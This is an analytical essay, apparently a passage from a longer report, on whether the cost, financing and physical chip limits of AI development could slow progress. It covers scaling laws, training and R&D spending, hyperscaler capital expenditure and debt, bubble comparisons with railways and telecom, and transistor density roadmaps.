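AI developers have a more direct way to estimate what an improvement will cost. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the compute, data and parameters used in training. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Douglas and Verstyuk give a typical form:

$$L = L_{\min} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{P^{\gamma}}$$

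*L* is now the error, *D* is the amount of data and *P* is the number of parameters. *B*, *G*, *β* and *γ* are constants that researchers fit to test runs. *L*ₘᵢₙ is a floor no model can get below, because nobody can predict every word a person will write next. The other two terms make up the reducible error.

Training compute, *C*, is roughly proportional to *D* times *P*. If *β* and *γ* are equal, the best use of extra compute is to increase data and parameters in proportion, so each grows as the square root of *C*. The reducible error then falls as *C* to the power −*α*, where *α* is half of *β*. Halving this error takes 2^(1/*α*) times as much compute.

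Douglas and Verstyuk report values of *α* between 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide range of models. The table converts these values into years. One column uses the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The other is based on a flat developer budget and chips that improve by 30% a year.

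| *α* | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Years at fivefold annual growth | Years on a flat budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 53 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times | 4.3 | 26 |
| 0.15 | 100 times | 2.9 | 18 |

(Better algorithms would shorten all of these times.)

The two ends of the range come from early studies of language models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of 0.05 in 2020, and the formula published by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022 gives about 0.15. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole error, whereas Hoffmann's describes only the reducible part, which falls faster. The million-fold figure is therefore probably too pessimistic. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got an exponent of about 0.18, which means about fifty times the compute would be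 enough.

None of this shows how much more useful the model becomes. By Hoffmann's formula, the main model his team trained had an error of 1.94, of which only 0.25 was reducible. A hundred times the compute would have lowered the total error to 1.81. Users don't care about that number, and the formula doesn't show whether a 6% reduction in error makes a model slightly more fluent or lets it do a job it previously couldn't.

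Small reductions in error can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 13% of such jobs. Halving the error rate raises this to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. Each halving also roughly doubles the length of the jobs that the model completes half the time.

This gives a way to test whether prediction error is a good guide to usefulness. If mistakes in real tasks fell in proportion to the reducible error, time horizons would have doubled about every three years, even at the favourable exponent of 0.15. METR found that they doubled every seven months. The example is crude, but a gap that large suggests most of the gain came from something other than better next-word prediction. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to further training after the initial stage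 and to letting models calculate for longer before they answer. Exponents can also be much higher outside language prediction. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a study of reinforcement learning with an exponent of 0.6, at which tripling the compute almost doubles performance.

### What it costs to build a frontier model

The largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute alone, according to Bengio and colleagues, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg charts estimates from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. Adjusted for inflation, the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, so the record has about doubled every year. These outside estimates are quite uncertain, but they fit Epoch AI's 2024 projection that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.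 Epoch AI also found that hardware accounted for 47% to 67% of development costs, research staff for most of the rest, and electricity for only 2% to 6%.

The final run is the cheap part. Before it starts, developers pay for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of three companies' research compute went into the final runs of released models:

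| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

At OpenAI's ratio, a $500 million run corresponds to about $5 billion of research spending. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs from the amount of computation and the rental price of chips. Excluding its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

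A company that follows the leaders can skip some of the experiments by reading their papers, studying their products, or training its own model on the outputs of theirs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly used about $10,000 of computing, not counting V3's initial training, to fine-tune its V3 model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, according to Bengio and colleagues. If catching up is cheaper, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

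Anthropic published more recent figures in 2026, in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. Keller also mentions marketing, and Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing rose 16-fold over the same period.

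If the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's capability index took five times the spending on research compute, each dollar bought about 60% less progress than it had a year earlier. In the chip industry, research productivity took more than a decade to fall that far. The comparison is very rough, since the periods don't match exactly and the spending includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Still, it suggests that research productivity may be falling much faster in AI than it did in chips. Anthropic's progress still sped up because its spending grew faster than productivity fell.

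### The price of a fixed AI capability

Once a model can do something, the price of doing it again falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so the paper calculated the cost of running a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. It then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score.

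| Test | Annual fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software result is compatible with no improvement. Including every model also makes the falls smaller, and some of the decline reflects tougher competition between sellers rather than better technology. But even if prices fall only fivefold a year, a result that costs $100 today will cost $4 in two years. Companies have continued to cut prices since the study ended. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

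Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Only five to seven models per test had held the record, so the exact rates are unreliable. Costs probably rose because the best models are larger and write out much longer chains of reasoning. If a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, it is still ten times as expensive to achieve after a tenfold fall in the price of computation.

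Higher scores depended more on higher spending in some tests than in others. With testing costs held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did without that limit. Spending mattered much less in mathematics, where a model that cost ten cents to test could match the score that a model costing one dollar to test had reached three months earlier.

The cost of running a model also affects the cost of building the next one. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks, and developers pay for every attempt. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if attempts become more expensive, developers will also get feedback more slowly.

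### Whether new technologies cost more

Keller is right about the cost of the next advance in AI chips. Each new factory costs more than the last, and the amount of research needed to double transistor density grew for decades. His claim about prices is also closer to the truth than it would have been twenty years ago, when every new generation made transistors much cheaper. But developers pay for computation, which still gets cheaper every year.

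For AI models, the gap between the two costs has widened. Building a model better than any before it costs more every year, while matching last year's best costs a fraction of what it did. This matters for Keller's conclusion because cheap copies can spread through society even if the best models stop improving. The copies also make it harder for the company that paid for the advance to earn its money back.

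Rising costs slow progress only when budgets stop rising with them. If the largest training run costs $500 million in 2026 and the cost doubles every year, it will reach $16 billion in 2031. Research compute would cost about $160 billion if it were about ten times the cost of the largest run, as it was at OpenAI in 2024. That is less than a quarter of the nearly $700 billion that Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. By 2036, the run would cost about $500 billion and the research about $5 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output. Spending therefore can't keep growing at the current rate much beyond the mid-2030s, but cost alone doesn't rule out another five years of such growth.

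## Whether returns can keep paying for the cost

If companies don't earn back what they spend on AI, they will cut that spending long before it approaches Germany's annual output. Keller argues that rising costs reduce the return on investment, but costs can rise for a long time without reducing it.

### When a more expensive step still pays

The return on an investment is what it earns beyond its cost, as a share of that cost. Suppose a company can improve a product in four steps, each costing twice as much as the last:

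| Step | Cost | Income it adds | Return on this step | Average return so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 billion | $3 billion | 200% | 200% |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | 150% | 167% |
| 3 | $4 billion | $6 billion | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | $8 billion | $7 billion | −12.5% | 40% |

The company should stop after step 3, because step 4 brings in less than it costs. The rising cost would not have been a reason to stop if the added income had also doubled each time. The added income would then have reached $24 billion at step 4, and every step would have returned 200%.

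Economists call the return on the next unit of spending the marginal return. The average return is a poor guide to it. After step 4, the company has still earned 40% on everything it has spent. An AI developer could likewise report healthy profits overall even though its latest model lost money.

The table shows private returns, which count only what the investor receives. The social return also counts gains and losses to everyone else, such as customers who get a better product for the same price. Competition can raise the private return above the social return. Suppose that if the company skips step 4, a rival will take that step and capture $3 billion of the company's existing income. Step 4 is then worth $10 billion to the company, a private return of 25%, but $3 billion of that is existing income it would otherwise lose to the rival. Competing companies can therefore keep spending after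 the industry as a whole has stopped profiting.

### Hanson and the worst project worth funding

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) applies marginal returns to the whole economy. He imagines every possible investment project ranked from best to worst. Investors fund them in order until the next one would pay less than they require. The return on the last project they fund sets the market rate, which affects how much people save. A technology that makes a few projects extremely profitable therefore does little for growth. To produce explosive growth, it has to raise the return on the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

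Hanson argues that spectacular projects need not raise growth by themselves, because investors race each other to build them. Nobody owns the right to build the first successful product of its kind, so rivals start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and the race uses up the extra value that waiting would have brought. If AI is such a race, investors as a group should expect only ordinary returns, however powerful the technology is.

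In Hanson's model, *s* is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, *A* is the total yearly return on the worst funded project, *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, *n* is population growth, and *i* is the investor's share of the total return. With his standard assumption about people's dislike of risk, the economy grows at rate *G*:

$$A = \frac{p - n}{i - s}, \qquad G = sA$$

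(Hanson presents the second formula as growth per person, but it matches his own table only as total growth.)

Hanson's figures for 1995 are *p* = 3%, *n* = 1.4% and *s* = 34%, and he assumes that *i* is 50%. The worst project that gets funded then returns 10% a year, and the economy grows by 3.4%. For the economy to grow by 14%, *s* would have to reach 45% and the worst project would have to return 32%. At *s* = 49%, growth would be 78% and the worst project would return 160%. Growth explodes as *s* approaches *i*, but only if even the worst funded investment more than doubles in a year. Hanson extended the historical rise in savings and put the transition to explosive growth around 2150.

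Hanson's argument concerns economic output, so it doesn't directly imply a limit on capability. He also doesn't rule out that AI could meet his condition. Almost every project needs labour, so a machine that could do most human jobs would improve almost every project, and Hanson argued in 2001 that such machines could raise growth rates tenfold or more. AI in 2026 is still far from being able to do most human jobs, and his list of bottlenecks includes land, energy and regulatory approval as well as skilled labour.

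### What four companies are spending

After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for the year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their forecasts totaled $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of October, and he expects about $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America estimates $1.16 trillion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

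World output is about $125 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year in money terms and the four companies' spending keeps growing by 77%, their spending passes 5% of world output after

$$\frac{\ln(0.05 \times 125 / 0.725)}{\ln(1.77/1.05)} \approx 4.1 \text{ years}$$

or around 2030. About three years later, it would exceed a quarter of world output, which is roughly what the whole world now invests in everything.

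So growth of 77% a year can't last far into the 2030s. But the 5% threshold is a round number, and spending could exceed it. British railway investment reached about 7% of national income in 1847. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, growth will be about 37%, and at that rate the same calculation gives eight years. Even if spending slowed, computing power would keep growing, because each dollar buys about 30% more of it every year.

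### Setting revenue against spending

OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. The later figures are less reliable. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A report in August had put annualised revenue at just over $40 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since they would imply a rise of about 70% in under seven weeks. For Anthropic, a single unnamed source told Reuters that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

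If both of the latest figures are right, the two companies take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four larger companies are investing. But the two amounts aren't directly comparable, because capital expenditure buys equipment that lasts for years. According to Fitzgerald's excerpts from its earnings call, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centres with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If the whole $730 billion were split the same way, and the data centres lasted 20 years on average, it would cost about $92 billion a year, or about $171 billion if the servers lasted only three years. Neither figure includes electricity, staff or interest, and the companies are still paying off earlier purchases.

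The four companies also use the equipment to sell other things, including advertising and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. But adding cloud revenue to that of OpenAI and Anthropic would count some money twice, because AI developers pay cloud companies for computing.

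The lifetime of the servers is partly an accounting choice. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some of them from six years to five because AI was developing quickly, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that the real lifetime was two or three years.

A chip can also lose most of its value while it still works. If new chips offer 30% more performance per dollar every year, computing that costs $100 today will cost $46 in three years and $21 in six. Old chips hold their value better than this when computing is scarce, and worse when there is a glut.

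### How much of it is borrowed

Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for their investments out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $402 billion in cash and they invested $257 billion. In the same period of 2026, they generated $498 billion and invested $497 billion, according to the Turkish site Hisse.net's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the earlier period and nothing in 2026.

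Hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, will fund about a third of their capital expenditure with debt in 2026 and 35% in 2027, according to Goldman Sachs estimates reported in Zeng's *AI Debt Risks Mount*. The US Federal Reserve, which also counts smaller borrowers, found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This was about 31% of the year's borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6%.

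Some of the risk doesn't appear as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven large technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started yet and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, such as contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A smaller company can borrow against such a lease to build a data centre, so the loan appears in the smaller company's accounts and not in those of the technology company that will pay the rent. The $3 trillion total is a maximum, before any discount for payments due years from now, and the Federal Reserve warns against comparing it directly with debt.

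Heavy borrowing has started to make credit more expensive. Investors now want higher returns for lending to these companies, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the cost of capital had risen significantly for weaker firms that depend on outside funding (quoted in Richter, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, 2026).

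Higher interest rates make fewer projects worth funding, but how long the chips last matters more. A company that borrows $100 for a chip and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays about $24 a year at 6% interest and $26 at 10%. If the chip lasts only three years and the company has to repay the loan in that time, it pays $37 a year even at 6%.

### The case for a bubble and the reply

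In a bubble, investors pay more for assets than their future income can justify. One reason to suspect a bubble in AI is what Barr calls circular financing. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that, by his count, cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud firms, which can spend the money on the investors' own chips and computing. Some of the apparent demand for chips therefore comes from the sellers' own money.

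There is little evidence that AI has raised revenue growth or profit margins outside the technology sector, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026). This fits McKinsey's finding that the share of companies reporting an effect on profits hadn't risen. Investors have become nervous. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. In November, 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

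The main reply is that customers are paying more and more. If the figures for OpenAI are right, its revenue has more than tripled in each of the past two years. At the rate reported for July, about seven weeks of Anthropic's revenue would cover what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48% in the third quarter. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. But the survey ended in July, and many of those executives expected to wait years for a payoff.

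Record profits are limited evidence that returns can keep covering the cost of technological growth. LaC News24 reports that seven large technology companies together earned about $142 billion in the third quarter, 21% more than a year earlier. Much of that profit comes from older businesses such as advertising and phones, and only a small part of the cost of a server bought in September has been deducted from it.

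Revenue growth is strong evidence that many customers want AI at current prices, but it doesn't show that the next data centre will pay for itself. Meta told investors that its Muse model is very expensive to run and that it expects a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year to help make it profitable. If Meta is right, its spending may be sensible, but the profit depends on an improvement that hasn't happened yet. Barr thinks AI could transform productivity and still disappoint investors because the returns come too late or are too small. He also allows that demand might use all the new capacity "and then some".

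### What happened after earlier crashes

British railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had authorised. But the network in Great Britain grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860. Construction slowed from almost 700 miles a year before 1850 to 300 a year afterwards, and passengers kept using the lines that investors had lost money on.

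The telecom crash of the early 2000s followed a similar course. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time, and several of the largest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. American telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half. Internet traffic still grew by at least 50% a year for most of the decade, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) adds that much of the internet's value, such as cloud computing and payment systems, came only later.

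Equipment can stay in use after a crash because its original cost no longer affects whether running it is profitable. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build and will earn $8 billion over its remaining life, after running costs. If its first owner goes bankrupt and it sells for $5 billion, the owner and its lenders together lose $5 billion, but the buyer makes $3 billion. The buyer would switch it off only if customers paid less than it cost to run.

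These examples are somewhat too favorable, since people remember railways and the internet because they succeeded. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew for 27 years after the British and French governments had written off most of its development costs, but nobody paid for a successor, and the top speed of passenger aircraft fell when it retired. A technology can therefore stay in use without improving after funding for its development ends.

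In *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, Schroeder (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve compares the data centre boom with the telecom boom and thinks data centre investment may soon exceed investment in the telecom boom. Fibre lasts for decades, so owners could leave it unused until demand caught up, but an AI chip that sits idle for three years may lose half its value. Only buildings, power lines and grid connections could be left unused as the fibre was, and these fall within the smaller part of Alphabet's technical spending.

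### What a funding halt would slow

Bengio and colleagues write that companies may sharply reduce their spending on larger training runs if AI investments fail to generate enough revenue. Training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. Because algorithms would keep improving, this counts here as a slower rate of progress rather than a ceiling, although they call it a "potential ceiling".

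Their figures allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. They report that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this is equivalent to 10 to 30 times as much compute each year, or 3.3 to 4.9 doublings. If training budgets stopped growing, compute would increase only as chips improved, by about 30% a year. The combined growth would then be a factor of 2.6 to 7.8, or 1.4 to 3 doublings, so progress on this measure would continue at roughly 40% to 60% of its former pace. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and budgets might shrink.

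Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In one, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did when it levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960. A large drop in investment is among the possible causes. In another, investors see lower returns and progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. In the other two, progress continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible, and experts disagree about which is most likely.

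If spending grows by 77% a year and chips improve by 30% a year, the computing power bought each year is 2.3 times the previous year's. At that pace, about four fifths of installed computing power is less than two years old. If new money stopped altogether, owners could run the existing hardware for several more years, as long as customers paid enough to cover electricity and maintenance. The next generation of chips would be at greater risk, because chipmakers need large orders to pay for new factories.

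Software would survive better, because a trained model's parameters don't wear out and running it doesn't require anyone to repay the cost of training it. Developers could still fine-tune existing models cheaply, and researchers could look for better algorithms using the compute already installed. If bankrupt data centres sold computing at a discount, some universities and small companies would have more of it than before. Businesses could keep adopting existing models, possibly at lower prices. Frontier models that need ten times the compute of their predecessors would be delayed until chips became much cheaper or a government paid for the training.

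## Physical ceilings on transistors and chips

How much cheaper chips can become depends partly on how much more calculation engineers can get out of a piece of silicon. Keller's third limit, the physical ceiling, applies here, and his one example, the transistor, certainly has one. Whether that ceiling matters for AI depends on how close chips are to it and how much they can improve without getting denser.

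### What "2 nanometres" means

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through another, the channel. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. That works out to a square about 100 nanometres wide for each transistor (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

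Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, but nothing on a "2-nanometre" (N2) chip is that size. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the names "industry marketing" and gives the real dimensions from imec, a Belgian research institute that plans future processes with the big chipmakers. On an N2 chip, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart and neighbouring wires 22.

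The next chip processes are named in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, is nominally 1.4 nanometres. According to IT之家's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report, an A14 memory cell covers slightly less than 0.017 square micrometres, the area of a square about 130 nanometres wide. Such a cell normally contains six transistors.

Silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so about 200 of them fit between one gate and the next. Chips are therefore far from running out of atoms in Keller's sense, but some parts of a transistor are only a few atoms thick, and those parts cause much of the difficulty.

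### What resists further shrinking

Transistors leak current when they get too small. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Once this layer was less than about seven atoms thick, significant numbers of electrons started to pass through it, as Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains. Manufacturers solved that problem in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide, which work in thicker layers.

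Current can also leak along the channel when the switch should be off. Chipmakers have reduced this leakage by wrapping the gate around three sides of the channel and then, in the N2 generation, around all four. The equipment maker Lam Research expects further problems near 1 nanometre, according to IT之家's *1nm 之后晶体管怎么走*. With a shorter gate, more electrons tunnel straight through the channel. A thinner channel impedes the useful current. Contacts have higher resistance as they shrink, and small errors in size or position ruin more chips.

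Wires have improved less than transistors. A chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) found that the charge needed per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which delays the signal.

On-chip memory has been shrinking slowly too. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports that TSMC's memory cells became 6% denser between its 5- and 3-nanometre processes and 11% denser in the step to N2, a total of 18% in about five years. TSMC promises a 28% improvement for A14, which would be a larger gain than either earlier step, but A14 isn't in production yet.

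Finally, manufacturers have to print these patterns with light. The finest detail, *R*, that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

$$R = k\,\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33 they print details of 13 nanometres, and newer "High-NA" machines, at 0.55, get down to 8. Wires spaced 22 nanometres apart need lines about 11 nanometres wide, so the older machines have to print them in more than one exposure.

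Cost limits the use of High-NA lithography machines more than physics does. TSMC does not plan to use them through 2029, and one of its executives called them "very, very expensive", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The company prefers to get more out of the machines it has.

### Dennard scaling and its end

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by *κ* (usually about 1.4 per generation). The power that a chip uses per unit area is

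$$\text{power density} = N\,C\,f\,V^2$$

*N* is the number of gates per unit area, which rises by *κ*². *C* is the capacitance of each gate's load, meaning the charge needed per volt, and it falls by *κ* because the wires are shorter. *f* is the clock frequency, the number of steps per second, which can rise by *κ* because smaller gates switch faster. *V* is the supply voltage, which falls by *κ*. As National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works out, these changes cancel:

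$$\kappa^2 \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa} \cdot \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{\kappa^2} = 1$$

Each generation therefore offered twice as many gates, running 40% faster, with no extra heat per square millimetre.

Leakage limited how far engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage, and below that threshold the current falls off exponentially. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold. That figure depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that voltages had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. They added that designers deliberately allowed some leakage because a lower threshold made the chip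 faster. At the best compromise, leakage used about 30% as much power as useful switching.

If voltage stays the same as transistors shrink, power density doubles with every generation. After five generations, the same area of chip would produce 32 times as much heat. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising clock frequencies, which reduces the increase to 40% per generation. Because power density still rises, modern chips often leave part of their circuitry switched off or running slowly.

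Most of the extra transistors went into parallel processing. Two units running at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and each can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 30%, each operation takes about half the energy, since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Horowitz and his co-authors warned that this works only when a program has enough independent work to divide among the units. Neural networks do, because they consist mostly of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time.

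The episode illustrates both what Keller describes and what he leaves out. Clock frequency had risen more than a thousandfold since the early 1970s, then levelled off at a few gigahertz within a few years. Progress measured by clock frequency therefore followed a textbook S-curve. But the H100, which runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than many desktop processors of 2004, does thousands of times as many calculations per second as they did.

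### How fast density is still rising

Nvidia's largest chip had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre in 2012 and its Blackwell chips of 2024 have about 130 million. Density therefore doubled every 3.6 years. (The number of transistors per chip grew faster because the chips also got bigger.)

Published plans are slower than that. TSMC promises that A14 will fit 23% more logic into the same area than N2, which entered mass production at the end of 2025. The two processes are about three years apart, and at that rate logic density would take a decade to double. A13, which TSMC (2026) plans for 2029, saves another 6% of area. A16, a process for AI chips, improves density by 7% to 10%, and its volume production has slipped from 2026 to 2027.

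imec's roadmap goes further ahead. Designers assemble chips from standard blocks called cells, so the height of a cell times the distance between gates is a reasonable guide to density. The last column is calculated from the dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*:

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Area relative to N2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
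| N2 | in production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

Density would rise a little more than threefold in twelve years, doubling about every seven. The gates stop getting closer together after A10, and from A7 onwards imec expects most of the gain to come from stacking the two types of transistor in a circuit instead of placing them side by side. Its researchers believe this design can keep density rising through at least A3 (imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*).

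Much of this roadmap is unproven. Lam Research has designed a stacked memory cell less than half the size of today's 3-nanometre cell, but only in simulation. Engineers also hope to move beyond silicon to transistor channels a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) describes such transistors, which imec, ASML and TSMC built with ordinary production equipment. About 94% of them worked, which is impressive for a laboratory, but at that rate a chip with 100 billion transistors would contain about six billion faulty ones.

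People who follow the industry differ in their assessments of chip scaling. Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (January 2026) that improvements in density, power and cost had "slowed to a crawl". The LessWrong post *The pace of progress 4 years later* argues that density has held up better than its author expected, and that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much scaling is possible in theory. The blogger Veedrac had earlier estimated that density could still improve 20- to 100-fold. These views are compatible, because physics may allow a chip 50 times as dense even if the industry can afford only a threefold improvement by 2038.

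### A forecast of when shrinking stops

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate when graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, would reach their limit. For Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, they analysed 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explained almost all the progress.

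The model limits both transistor size and the number of cores. Transistors can't shrink below 0.7 nanometres, and in most simulations they stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores can grow until each has the fewest transistors it can work with, probably around a million. The GPU with the fewest transistors per core in the data had 600,000. Both trends continue at their historical pace until they reach these limits. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

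Later chips have reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from January 2025, performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, up from 0.83 × 10¹⁴ for its 2022 predecessor. The lowest ceilings in the forecast were therefore too low, but this doesn't refute the forecast as a whole, since the top of the range is still almost ten times higher.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have improved much more at 16-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit. The H100 does 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the B200, a Blackwell product with twice as much silicon, does only about 80 trillion. For 16-bit operations, the figure rose from 989 trillion to about 2,250 trillion. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers, so Nvidia used the extra transistors to speed up those operations. The forecast concerns 32-bit performance, which matters less and less for AI.

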